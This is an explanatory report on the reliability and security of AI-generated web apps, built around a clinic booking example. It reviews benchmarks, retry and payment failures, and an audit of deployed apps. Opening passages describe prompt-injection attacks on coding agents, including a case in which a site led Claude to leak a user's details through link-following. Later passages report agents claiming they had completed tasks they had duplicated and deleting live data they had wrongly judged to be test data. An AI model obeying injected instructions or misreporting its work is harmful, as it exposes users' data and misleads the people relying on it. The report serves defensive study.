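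This is a strong result, but it can't rule out successful attacks. The 720 attempts came from only 72 scenarios, so they aren't 720 independent tests. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, 72 without a success would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. Real attackers also study the defense and keep adapting, so their attacks aren't a random sample.

Anthropic also measured how well auto mode stops harmful actions in general. In a study of 1,053 paid developers, researchers replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it, so asking the user is evidently a weak safeguard, even when the user is a programmer. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands, far more than the developers did, but it would still have let some through.

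Willison wants independent confirmation before he accepts that Anthropic has solved the problem. He doubts that auto mode could stop a package whose instructions tell the agent to download files with a second package before running the tests. The request looks like routine setup, but the second package steals the data. He also notes that the newest models have become good at getting past firewalls when an instruction appears legitimate. He prefers to keep harmful tools and data away from agents altogether.

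In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got Claude, Anthropic's chat assistant, to leak personal data. To prevent leaks, Claude could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Paul got around this restriction with a site that asked Claude to find its user's profile by following links one letter at a time. The sequence of links spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links on the pages it fetched, a fix that works even if a malicious page fools the model.

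The better results apply to particular models inside Claude Code, with auto mode checking each action. The clinic's manager can't count on them, because an agent she adds to her app through a prompt-to-app platform may use a different model and have no such check.

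## Failures that need no attacker

The clinic's app can also fail when nobody attacks it. On Sunday evening, the manager tests it with five invented patients. She is the only user, the text-message service responds in half a second, and her few test messages cost pennies. On Monday, the app runs under conditions she didn't test. Forty patients open the calendar at once, some type phone numbers in formats she never tried, an outside service is slow, and every request adds to a bill.

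Automated tests written by the AI system may miss these failures too. Waseem and colleagues found that their tools mostly tested cases in which everything goes right. In one prototype, the login tests kept passing although nobody could reach the pages behind the login. The tests checked mock replies that the model had made up, so they never ran the real login code. Someone found the fault by trying the app by hand, but one person testing by hand rarely finds faults that depend on timing or on what other people are doing.

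### A payment whose reply is lost

Suppose the manager adds a $40 deposit, which patients pay by card when they book. The app's server sends a charge request to Stripe, a payment company. Stripe charges the card, but the connection drops and the reply never arrives. After thirty seconds, the server times out and sends the request again. Stripe treats this as a new request, and the patient pays $80.

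Never retrying would also be wrong, because sometimes the charge did fail. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes a third possibility, that the original request is still running and will finish later. In that case, even checking the list of charges before retrying doesn't help, because the first charge isn't on it yet.

The remedy is a unique request identifier, or idempotency key. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains how its version works, and the clinic's app would use it like this:

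1. When the patient presses "Pay", the server creates a random identifier and saves it with the booking.
2. The server sends the charge request with the identifier attached.
3. Stripe charges the card and stores the result under the identifier, but the reply gets lost.
4. The server sends the same request again with the same identifier.
5. Stripe recognizes the identifier and returns the stored result without charging the card again. The patient pays $40.

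The code must create one identifier per payment and reuse it for every attempt, or Stripe will treat the retry as a new charge. Stripe may delete an identifier once it is 24 hours old, and the same request would then charge the card again. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) therefore compares the longest possible delay between attempts with the identifier's lifetime. An app that retries failed payments every night could easily exceed that lifetime.

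Preventing a second charge doesn't always establish whether the first one succeeded. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) deliberately dropped or delayed the replies to AI agents' actions. Three simple setups each repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials. A setup that blocked repeats but never checked the outcome left all 100 trials unresolved, while one that also checked the outcome resolved all 100. If the clinic's server stops waiting before a reply arrives, the app must look up the payment later, or a patient who has paid will still have a booking marked "payment pending".

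Incoming requests can also repeat. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) reports a case from May 1, 2026, in which an outside system asked a service to start a job. The service started it, but a machine between them returned an error, and eight seconds later the outside system sent the identical request again. The developers fixed this the same day by having the service recognize an identical request within 30 seconds and return its original reply. The clinic's app could likewise receive Stripe's notice of a completed payment twice, and it shouldn't count that payment as two deposits.

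### When an agent decides whether to retry

An AI agent that books appointments or sends messages faces the same uncertainty. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs on six simulated services, including billing and email. Most runs included a deliberate fault. When a reply was lost but the agent could look up what had happened, the six strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs. When the original request was still in progress, they repeated it in 56% of runs, typically because they looked, found nothing and tried again. In 90% of the runs with a repeated action, the agent reported that it had completed the task.

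Waiting longer before checking helped only partly. When delays lasted up to two hours, waiting an hour still left duplicates in 16% of runs. Offering an identifier for every action cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, and none of the 432 retries that reused the original identifier after such a delay caused a duplicate. These rates apply only after a fault has occurred, so they don't show how often the clinic's agent would duplicate a message in an ordinary week.

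Liu and colleagues' results are one reason to have the app's code, rather than the model, choose the identifier. They gave GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, a valid identifier and an invalid one. It reused the valid identifier in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled the invalid one "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models chose correctly every time.

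### One request, 64 calls

Retries also cost money. Suppose the manager adds a paid AI service that reads each patient's reason for visiting and suggests how long the appointment should be. The browser page sends a request to the server, which uses a ready-made package to call the AI service. The page, the server and the package each try a request up to four times.

One morning the AI service is overloaded. It does the work and charges for it, but replies too late. The package makes four calls and reports a failure, so the server runs the package again, up to four times in all. The page then sends its own request to the server up to four times. At a hypothetical price of 5 cents per call, the bill grows like this:

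| What retries | Calls for one booking | Cost of one booking | Cost of 200 bookings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | $0.05 | $10 |
| The package | 4 | $0.20 | $40 |
| The package and the server | 16 | $0.80 | $160 |
| The package, the server and the page | 64 | $3.20 | $640 |

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter from its guide to running large services, gives the same calculation for a database under three layers of software. All 64 calls occur only if every attempt fails, so the manager never sees them in a demonstration where the first attempt succeeds. Reading the code one part at a time might not reveal the problem either, because four attempts look reasonable in each part. If the slow service sent text messages instead, one patient could receive 64 reminders.

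The extra calls can also prolong the overload that caused them. Google describes a service that can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and clients retry those a second later on top of the next 10,100, so the excess keeps growing. Google advises retrying in only one layer of the software, limiting the number of attempts, and spacing them at increasing, partly random intervals. A spending cap would limit the clinic's bill, but it wouldn't fix the retries.

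Many services also set a rate limit, a maximum number of requests in a given period, and refuse any beyond it. An app that stayed under the limit with three test reminders may exceed it when sending two hundred at eight in the morning. If the code neither waits nor resends the refused messages, patients at the end of the list get no reminder. A refusal is easier to handle than a timeout, because the app has confirmation that the message didn't go out. In Li's tests, explicit errors such as rate limits and outages led to duplicates in only 0.4% of runs.

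### Two patients and one slot

Two patients see that Tuesday at ten is free and press "Book" within the same second. The server checks the slot for the first patient, then checks it for the second before saving the first booking. The slot is free both times, so the server saves both bookings. The manager could test the app alone all evening without seeing this happen. The fix is a database rule that allows only one booking per slot, so that the second save fails and the app prompts that patient to choose another time.

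Staff can overwrite each other's work in a similar way. The receptionist and the doctor open the same booking, and the receptionist corrects the phone number. The doctor's page still holds the old number, so when the doctor adds a note and saves the whole form, the wrong number comes back. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (2026) calls this a lost update. Some databases detect it and reject the later change, but the developer still has to make the app handle the rejection. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reproduced one in deer-flow, ByteDance's widely used agent application, which lost the data without reporting an error. An agent that takes a minute between reading a booking and changing it leaves more time for this to happen.

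A booking can also stop halfway. The app now charges the card, saves the appointment and sends a text. If the save fails after the charge, the patient has paid for an appointment that doesn't exist. A database can group its own changes into a transaction, so either all of them take effect or none do, but it can't reverse a charge at Stripe. The app is safer if it first saves the booking as "awaiting payment", then charges the card and confirms the booking. A regular check can then find bookings that were never confirmed.

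Agents also have trouble with half-finished work. When Li interrupted a batch of database entries halfway, four models created duplicates in 25% of runs. They created none when an identifier let the service resume where it had stopped.

### Errors that nobody sees

Suppose the text-message company renames the phone number field in its interface. Every reminder now fails, although nobody has touched the clinic's app. If the code reports the error, the manager can ask the AI system to fix it. But if the code catches the error and carries on, bookings still work and the manager may learn of the problem only when patients stop turning up. *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for generated code that runs without crashing but doesn't do what the user intended.

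The AI system can introduce such mismatches itself while making other changes. In one of Waseem and colleagues' projects, it rewrote how one service handled logins, and the services that depended on it stopped working. In another, it created a second copy of a database file with slightly different function names. The app used one copy, but the AI system later wrote code for the other, so parts of the app failed silently.

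Even automated checks can fail this way. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) followed one agent system in daily use and found 67 checks whose code was stored under a name that the checking program didn't read. For months the program ran none of them but recorded all 67 as passed. The developers discovered the fault when they deliberately broke something to test a new check and the check still passed. The manager could run a similar test by entering a wrong key for the text-message company and seeing whether the app alerts her.

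Logs, the records a program keeps of its own activity, help people find such faults later. In *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026) examined 4,550 code changes that coding agents proposed in 81 open-source projects. In 58.4% of the projects, the agents changed logging less often than people did. Explicit requests for logging were rare, and the agents failed to comply with 67% of them. People made 72.5% of the later repairs to the logs, and the clinic has nobody to make such repairs.

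### When an agent can change live data

Suppose the manager asks a coding agent to remove her test bookings. The agent finds thirty bookings without phone numbers, treats them as the test data and deletes them. But they are real patients' bookings that the receptionist copied from the paper diary. The deletion takes effect immediately in the live database, and the clinic cannot undo it without a backup.

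Mistaken beliefs of this kind are a common cause of failure. *Failure as a Process* (2026) analyzed 1,794 runs of coding agents using seven leading models. Most failures came from something the agent wrongly believed or didn't know, and they typically began early and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave agents chains of twenty requests from the histories of real projects. Agents that could complete most of the requests when given them separately completed only about half of the chains, because later work built on mistakes they hadn't noticed. When asked to review code, they could barely tell correct code from incorrect code, so asking the clinic's agent to double-check its choice may not save the thirty bookings.

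The manager could instruct the agent never to delete real bookings. But the agent believes that these are test bookings, so it can follow the instruction as it understands it and still delete them. The instruction relies on the same judgment that has already failed. A missing permission doesn't, because the database refuses the deletion whatever the agent believes. The clinic could give the agent its own database account with limited rights:

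```sql
grant select, insert on table appointments to booking_agent;
```

If the account has no other rights, it can read and add bookings but can't change or delete them. Leaving out `update` matters because an agent that can't delete a booking could still overwrite everything in it. The protection fails if the agent finds a more powerful credential in the project's files, such as Supabase's "service_role" key. The restriction also means a person must remove the test bookings, or at least approve their removal.

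The nearest experimental evidence comes from Li's tests. Even the strongest models often created duplicates when a request was still in progress, despite an explicit instruction to perform each action exactly once. Reusing an identifier that the service enforced prevented the duplicates. Li didn't test deletions, so the case for removing permission to delete is based mainly on how databases work.

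### Evidence on generated code

*Alipay-PIBench* (Ying, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the clinic's payment problem. It tested six models on adding Alipay payments to existing apps, including a doctor-appointment system, and on making payments safer where the basic connection already worked. The safety tasks covered problems such as repeated payment notices and refunds. When the models had a guide from Alipay installed, their solutions to these tasks passed an average of 97% of the end-to-end tests, but only 61% of the checks in which an AI system reviewed the code for payment safety and consistent records. The gap suggests that a payment can work in every test while the code still lacks protections that the task required. It doesn't show how many apps would charge a patient twice, because the two sets of checks covered different requirements and AI reviewers make mistakes.

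*FlowCheck* (2026) studied a process closer to how the manager builds her app. It used Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable to generate four small web apps, then prompted each system to add and change features. It found 23 distinct failures, including at least one in every app and from every system. The study did not compare the apps with human-written ones, and it tested how well they worked after changes to their code, not under heavy use or with slow services.

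Comparisons of AI and human programmers have given mixed results. CodeRabbit, which sells code review and so has a commercial interest in the result, compared 470 proposed changes to open-source software, 320 with AI input and 150 by humans only, according to ITPro's *AI is creating more software flaws*. Loker (2025), in *Our new report*, says gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in the AI changes, and faults involving simultaneous use or dependencies about twice as common. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) studied 37,623 proposed changes, 4,027 of them by people, and tracked the accepted ones for 90 days. On several measures of quality and maintenance, the five coding agents differed more from each other than from people. The clinic's choice of agent may therefore matter as much as whether an AI system wrote the code.

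There is less evidence on reliability than on security. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* found mixed results on short-term quality and far fewer reports of long-term outcomes. Deng and colleagues audited deployed vibe-coded apps for vulnerabilities, but none of these reliability studies counts double charges or lost bookings across such apps. Those failures are harder to study from outside. A researcher can sometimes find an unprotected table by visiting the clinic's app, but would need the clinic's payment records and appointment book to find a patient who paid twice.

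## Controlled tests of AI-generated code

Researchers can test the security of AI-generated code without a clinic's records by having an AI system write the code and then attacking it themselves. They run two sets of tests on the same code because an app can work as intended and still show one patient's bookings to another. Functional tests check that the code works, and security tests try something it should prevent, such as using one patient's login to read another's booking.

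A program that does nothing has no vulnerabilities, so a solution counts as secure only if it also works. The results are given as two percentages, the share of all solutions that work and the share that both work and are secure. Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that working code is secure. This is the figure that matters to the clinic's manager, because she can see that her app works but not whether it is secure.

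### Attacks on finished programs

*BaxBench* (2025) applies this method to back ends, the server programs that answer a browser's requests. It tests 11 models on 392 tasks, which combine 28 scenarios with 14 programming frameworks. When a program passes the functional tests, the researchers run attacks designed by security experts against it. These attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs.

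The share of programs with security flaws is at least half, since a program that withstands the prepared attacks may have a flaw that none of them tried. A successful attack is better evidence of a flaw than a scanner warning, which may be a false alarm. But the models tested are from early 2025 or before, and the rate for current models could be quite different.

### Features that people first got wrong

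Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested coding agents on much larger software. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from open-source Python projects that average 236,000 lines of code. In each project, a programmer once wrote a feature with a vulnerability, and someone later fixed it. The researchers turned this history into a test:

1. They took the project as it was just before the fix and had an AI agent delete the vulnerable feature.
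2. The agent then wrote a request for the missing feature, which described what the feature should do without mentioning the flaw.
3. The coding agent under test received the project and the request, and wrote the feature.
4. The researchers ran the project's functional tests, then the security tests that had come with the original fix.

A task was kept only if the old vulnerable version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the fixed version passed both. People also checked the security tests and rewrote any that would have rejected a different but equally safe solution.

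SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, wrote working code in 57.0% of the tasks when it ran on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, and code that was both working and secure in 11.8%. Of the 106 working solutions, 22 (about 21%) were secure, so a user who accepted any working solution would have accepted vulnerable code about four times in five. An earlier version of the paper, which used 200 tasks, gave the often-quoted figures of 61% working and 10.5% both working and secure, meaning that about 17% of the working solutions were secure.

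The other 11 combinations of agent and model each produced secure code in at most 12.9% of the tasks, although all of them had a general reminder to consider security. Naming the exact weakness to avoid raised SWE-agent's score only to 15.1%. Claude solved the most tasks, far more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but on the tasks that all four models solved, 18% of Claude's solutions were secure, compared with 30% of Gemini's.

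A failed security test can mean a serious flaw or a fairly subtle one. Zhao and colleagues describe a password check that an agent wrote for Django, a framework for building websites. It accepted correct passwords and rejected wrong ones, but it responded slightly too quickly for some accounts, so a stranger who timed the responses could work out which usernames existed. On a clinic's site, that might reveal who is a patient, but it is a much smaller leak than a table of appointments that anyone can read.

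### Results for 2026 models

The security company Endor Labs has run newer agents on the SusVibes tasks. Its leaderboard, the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, covered 21 combinations of agent and model by June 2026, and the company has since added more. Endor Labs tells the agents to follow security best practices. It excludes a few tasks from the score because their security tests require details that nobody could reasonably guess. The last column below is the second percentage divided by the first.

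| Agent and model | Result from | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2026 | 55.3% | 7.8% | 14% |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 84.9% | 11.2% | 13% |
| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | By September 2026 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
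| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |

From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, the agents got much better at writing working code, but that code was no more likely to be secure. GPT-5.5 wrote working code exactly as often as Opus 4.6, but its code was secure more than twice as often, so a functional score is a poor guide to security. The three newest models are clearly better than those from the spring, but more than half of their working solutions still fail the security tests.

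One task shows what the better models do differently. It involved Home Assistant, a program for controlling smart homes, which has a page where the owner can read the error log. The original programmer had served the log as a plain file, which skipped the login check, so anyone on the network could read it. The owner would have seen the same log with or without the check. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 read the project's code for 38 turns before its first edit. It found that plain files bypass the check, so it put the log behind a login, which no other agent on the leaderboard had done at that point.

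The fixes for all these flaws are public, so a model may have been trained on them. Endor Labs uses software to flag suspicious solutions, has a language model judge them, and counts confirmed cases of memorization as failures. Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 on security by 37.4% to 32.4% under this rule, but Opus 5 would lead by 46.4% to 41.3% if memorized solutions counted. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports 16 flagged solutions for Astra and no confirmed case. It also gives Fable 5.1's security score as 36.9%, a difference of about one task. The automated judge can miss memorized solutions or wrongly confirm them, and each agent gets only one try per task, so a gap of two or three points between models means little.

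Endor Labs sells a security tool for coding agents, so low scores help its business. A study with a different sponsor reached a similar conclusion. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Ilya Kabanov of The Weather Report tested Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 tasks from two established benchmarks. The models solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to catch. These ranges imply that between about 25% and 43% of the working answers avoided that flaw. Checkmarx, which sells application security, paid for the study and says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.

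### Veracode's 45%

The claim that nearly half of AI-generated code is insecure usually goes back to Veracode, a company that sells code scanning. Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reports that Veracode gave 80 coding tasks to more than 100 models, and 45% of the results contained a vulnerability. Every task could be done securely or insecurely, so the figure measures how often models chose the insecure way on such tasks, not the share of all AI-written code that has a flaw.

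The average pass rate barely changed for a year. It was 56% in Veracode's July report, *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). In October, Veracode (2026) reported 62%, which it called the first meaningful gain since the series began. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for the highest pass rate at 73%, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest of the 18 models at 44%. Each edition covers a different set of models, so the average can change without any single model improving.

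The best score in Veracode's tests has risen by one percentage point in almost a year. SecurityBrief Asia's *OpenAI AI models lead secure code generation as rivals stagnate* (2025) reported that GPT-5 Mini had reached 72% in November 2025. Veracode presents the current best score, 73%, as a record, ahead of the 68% that GPT-5.5 scored in July. The main improvement is that more models now come close to the best score.

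The October edition covered only four kinds of weakness, and the pass rates differ enormously:

| Weakness | What goes wrong | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | The code protects data with a method that attackers can break | 87% |
| SQL injection | Text that a visitor types becomes part of a database command | 84% |
| Cross-site scripting | Text that a visitor types runs as code in someone else's browser | 18% |
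| Log injection | Text that a visitor types forges entries in the app's records | 13% |

These four rates average about 51%, so the headline figure of 62% can't be their simple average. It also hides large differences between categories. In a cross-site scripting attack on the clinic, a stranger would type a small program into the "reason for visit" box, and the receptionist's browser would run it when she opened the booking. The program could then do whatever her login allows. Veracode attributes most of the recent gain to better results on cross-site scripting tasks, although models still fail more than four in five of them. Many web frameworks automatically prevent displayed text from running as code, so a complete app may do better than code written for a separate task.

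None of Veracode's four categories covers missing authorization, so an app could pass every test and still let one patient read another's bookings.

Veracode uses the results to sell its product. Its October announcement recommends combining a mid-priced model with Veracode's scanning over using the most expensive model. This commercial interest calls for caution about its advice, and perhaps its choice of tasks, but the company also reported an improvement that makes its product look slightly less necessary.

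### Five rounds of revision

All these tests stop after one request, whereas the clinic's manager asks for a change, looks at the result and asks for another. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, studied how repeated revision affects code that starts out secure. They took ten programs in C and Java, including a login check and a database query, and confirmed with scanners and expert review that none had a known vulnerability. OpenAI's GPT-4o then revised each program ten times in a row, with no human corrections in between. They did this with four kinds of request, producing 400 revised versions.

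After five rounds of revision, critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. The baseline is presumably one of the first revisions, because the original programs had no known vulnerabilities and a percentage rise from zero is undefined. The average number of vulnerabilities of all severities, which is easier to interpret, rose from 2.1 per program after the first round to 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three rounds.

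The kind of request made a large difference:

| What the researchers asked for | Vulnerabilities found | Of these, critical |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Faster or leaner code | 124 | 37 |
| "Better" code, with no details | 67 | 14 |
| Better security | 38 | 7 |

Requests for new features weakened security the most overall, and beginners mostly ask for these. In one sequence, the researchers kept adding features to a secure login check. By the sixth round it had a risk of SQL injection, by the eighth its new password recovery leaked information, and by the tenth its fallback logins had errors. Even requests for better security introduced flaws, partly because the model replaced standard encryption code with its own.

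Longer programs have more places for flaws, but this only partly explains the result. For every 10% increase in the code's complexity, vulnerabilities rose by about 14%. The experiment had no group of human programmers adding the same features, so it can't separate the effect of AI revision from the effect of adding features. GPT-4o is also obsolete, and many of the flaws were memory errors in C, which a typical web app does not have. The result supports checking an app again after each change, but the 37.6% figure can't be used to predict what would happen at the clinic.

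### From a test score to a live app

Each SusVibes task contains a mistake that a real programmer made, and each Veracode task can be done in an insecure way, so the test scores don't measure the share of AI-generated apps that strangers could break into. Much of the clinic's app is unlike these tasks. A page that displays the opening hours, for example, gives a stranger nothing to steal, even if the AI system wrote it badly. Results can also vary widely with the choice of tasks, languages and models. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026), which studies how AI systems repair the code that sets up servers, cites earlier work in which 12% to 65% of AI-written code broke secure-coding standards.

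In other ways the tests may understate the danger. They score one task at a time, but an app has many features, and a single flaw may be enough to compromise it. If the clinic's app had ten sensitive features, each with an independent 90% chance of being secure, the chance that all ten were secure would be about 35% (0.9¹⁰). SusVibes also averages only 3.5 security tests per task, all aimed at the flaw in the original code, so a solution that passes them may have a different flaw.

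SusVibes also tests different software from the clinic's app. It covers broken access control, but its tasks involve adding features to large Python projects. The clinic's app is small and new, and if it was built with Lovable, its safety depends largely on row-level security rules in a database. A model could do well on the SusVibes tasks and still write those rules badly.

The scores don't measure how likely someone is to find and use a flaw. The attackers in *BaxBench* are experts who have access to the program and know what kind of mistake to look for. Because the tests examine only the code, a program gets the same score whether it runs on the manager's laptop or on a public site with a thousand patients. The tests are useful evidence of how often AI systems write flawed code, but they can't measure how much risk connecting it to the internet adds.

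### Comparisons with human programmers

The best-known experiments with people used early AI assistants, which suggested code for a programmer to accept or edit. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry and colleagues gave programmers security-related tasks with or without such an assistant. Those with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code and, according to Shukla and colleagues, often rated their insecure solutions as secure. Sandoval and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *Lost at C* (2023), in which students wrote a C program. Students with an assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than those without.

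Asare and colleagues compared Copilot with human developers in *Is GitHub's Copilot as bad as humans at introducing vulnerabilities in code?* (2023). They collected vulnerabilities that people had written and gave Copilot the code that came just before each one. Copilot reproduced the vulnerability in about a third of the cases and wrote the fixed version in about a quarter. The study did not find Copilot consistently worse than human developers. But it included only cases where a person had already made the mistake, so the human failure rate was 100% by selection.

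These studies tested AI assistants that are now obsolete, and the participants were programmers who wrote much of the code themselves, whereas the clinic's manager writes none of it. The overconfidence that Perry and colleagues observed may well be worse in someone who can't read the code at all, but their experiment didn't test that.

In a comparison from November 2026, Secure Code Warrior, which sells secure-coding training and AI governance software, had more than 30 models build over 15,000 apps and counted between 0.24 and 3.66 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines. Its baseline was a Stanford University figure of roughly 0.08 per 1,000 lines for code changes written only by people. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that AI code has between 3 and 46 times as many vulnerabilities.

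The two figures come from studies with different methods, as Secure Code Warrior acknowledges. The models it tested built whole apps from scratch, while the Stanford figure describes changes that people submitted to existing software. A difference in what the researchers counted as a vulnerability could also produce a large gap by itself. The 15-fold range among the models is more reliable because the company tested them all in the same program. The choice of model evidently matters a great deal, whatever the human rate is.

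Like the Copilot study, SusVibes can't provide the missing human rate, because a programmer had already failed every task. The human score is therefore zero by construction, and GPT-6 Astra's 34% doesn't show whether it is a safer programmer than a person. A fair test would give the same feature requests to agents and to programmers who hadn't worked on them, then run the same hidden security tests on both groups' code. The tasks would have to come from ordinary features, including ones that the original programmer got right, and neither group could look up the published code.

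## An audit of 200 deployed apps

Deng and colleagues audited 200 AI-generated web apps that were live on the internet and found at least one vulnerability in 182 of them (91%). The audit measures how many finished, published apps have flaws, which test scores on single features don't show.

The audit resembles the clinic's situation more closely than any benchmark does, because it covers whole apps that people chose to publish. How much weight to give the 91% figure depends on which apps the researchers picked and what they counted as a vulnerability.

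### From 74,800 repositories to 200 apps

The apps came from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Each project has a repository, which holds its files and a record of every change.

| What the researchers kept | How many remained |
|---|---|
| Repositories with traces of Claude Code or Lovable | 74,800 |
| Documented apps and tools, neither tiny nor enormous | 38,078 |
| Apps that an AI system started and at least 90% wrote | 9,041 |
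| Web apps among these | 8,695 |
| Web apps with a working public address | 984 |
| Random sample for the audit | 200 |

Both tools leave traces in a project, such as a folder named `.claude` or a hidden line in the web page that lists Lovable as the author. The researchers dropped tutorials, examples, and projects with fewer than 500 lines of code or fewer than ten recorded changes. They kept a project only if an AI tool had made its first recorded change, at least 90% of all changes, and at least 90% of the lines. They identified the AI's work from labels that the tools attach to it, such as a note crediting Claude as co-author.

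These labels show who wrote the code, but not whether anyone read it. The sample could include apps whose programmers carefully reviewed every change, so some may not be vibe-coded in Willison's sense. The speed of the work suggests thorough review was rare. Among the 9,041 apps, the median size was 8,254 lines of code, and the median time from the first recorded change to the last was 8.39 days. A beginner could hardly review that much code in that time, though an experienced programmer might review the parts that matter for security.

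### Four audits, a probe and two reviewers

The apps used too many languages and frameworks for conventional scanners to handle well, so Deng and colleagues had AI agents look for flaws. Each app went through four separate audits. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, did two of them, and GitHub Copilot, running GPT-5.3-Codex, did the other two. Each agent used a different set of security instructions for its second audit. The 800 audits produced 11,150 reports of possible flaws, many of them duplicates or false alarms. The researchers narrowed them down in three steps:

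1. With help from AI agents, they merged duplicates and kept only flaws that an AI-written change had introduced. This left 2,125 candidates.
2. Another agent traced whether input from a user could reach the faulty code and whether some other safeguard would stop it. It then tried to confirm the flaw with a harmless probe of the live app. After this step, 1,287 candidates remained.
3. Two of the authors, both with security expertise, independently read the code and checked the live site. They counted a flaw only if both judged it exploitable, which left 1,186.

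In the clinic's app, a harmless probe might request a single booking without logging in and check whether the server returned it. If row-level security blocked the request, the researchers counted the report as a false alarm, even if the app's own code lacked a check. They also ignored some missing precautions that nobody could exploit directly, such as a limit on how often a visitor can send requests.

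The checks in steps 2 and 3 eliminated 939 of the 2,125 candidates, or 44%. Counting the agents' reports without these checks would therefore have greatly exaggerated the problem. The human reviewers agreed closely, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

But the reviewers saw only what the agents passed on to them, so they couldn't catch flaws that the agents had overlooked or wrongly dismissed. To estimate how many flaws were missed this way, two security researchers who had not helped design the method examined 20 repositories without seeing the earlier results. They found nothing that the method had missed, but with only 20 repositories, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 15%.

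The method also found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a practice app that is insecure on purpose. That test is less convincing because the flaws are public and the models may have seen many of them in training, although some became known only later.

### What the audit found

The vulnerable apps had a median of six flaws. If the 200 apps are a fair sample of the 984, the share of vulnerable apps among all 984 is probably between about 86% and 94%, so sampling error is a minor concern.

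The reviewers rated 219 flaws critical and 561 high, together 65.77% of all flaws. The share of apps with at least one critical or high flaw could be higher or lower.

| OWASP category | What goes wrong | Flaws | Critical flaws | Apps affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | The app doesn't properly check what a person may do | 339 | 71 | 64.0% |
| Injection | Text from outside runs as a command or as code | 199 | 32 | 54.0% |
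| Authentication failures | The app doesn't properly check who a person is | 176 | 47 | 51.5% |
| Cryptographic failures | The app protects secrets or private data badly | 112 | 52 | 36.5% |
| Security misconfiguration | The app runs with unsafe settings | 108 | 12 | 36.5% |
| Five other categories | Various, including outdated packages and poor logging | 252 | 5 | 6.0% to 28.5% each |

The three largest categories account for 60% of the flaws. Broken access control is by far the largest, and Veracode's four categories do not include it. About three-quarters of the access control flaws were in server code. Cryptographic failures were less common, but the reviewers rated nearly half of them critical.

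One app, which belonged to a healthcare provider, had broken access control that exposed a large amount of customer information. Another flaw would have let an attacker run commands on the server and take full control of it. Deng and colleagues don't report that anyone did.

Larger apps had more flaws, but fewer for their size:

| Lines of code | Apps | Flaws per app | Flaws per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
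| Up to 5,000 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 to 8,000 | 78 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 8,000 to 20,000 | 83 | 6.28 | 0.53 |
| More than 20,000 | 24 | 12.38 | 0.22 |
| All | 200 | 5.93 | 0.41 |

Deng and colleagues warn against assuming that a small app is secure because it has little code. The warning is fair, since even the smallest apps averaged two flaws, although there were only 15 of them. But for someone deciding whether to publish an app, the total number of flaws matters more than the number per thousand lines. A stranger may need only one flaw to get in, and the largest apps averaged almost six times as many as the smallest. The agents may also have searched large apps less thoroughly, which could explain some of the decline in flaws per thousand lines.

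The table also gives a reason to distrust comparisons of flaw density between studies. Density varies almost fourfold with app size within this one study, so two studies can produce very different figures just because one covered larger programs. The same caution applies to the overall density of 0.41, which is about five times the human baseline of 0.08 that Secure Code Warrior used.

### Eight ways the flaws arose

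To find out how each flaw got into the app, two authors read the code, its comments and its change history. They labeled the flaws without a fixed list of causes, then merged the labels into eight failure modes in three groups. Memory defects occur when the agent loses track of a security requirement as the project grows. Objective defects occur when getting something to work takes priority over keeping it secure. Knowledge defects occur when the agent or the user doesn't recognize what security requires.

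| Group | Failure mode | Example from the audit | Flaws | Rated critical or high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
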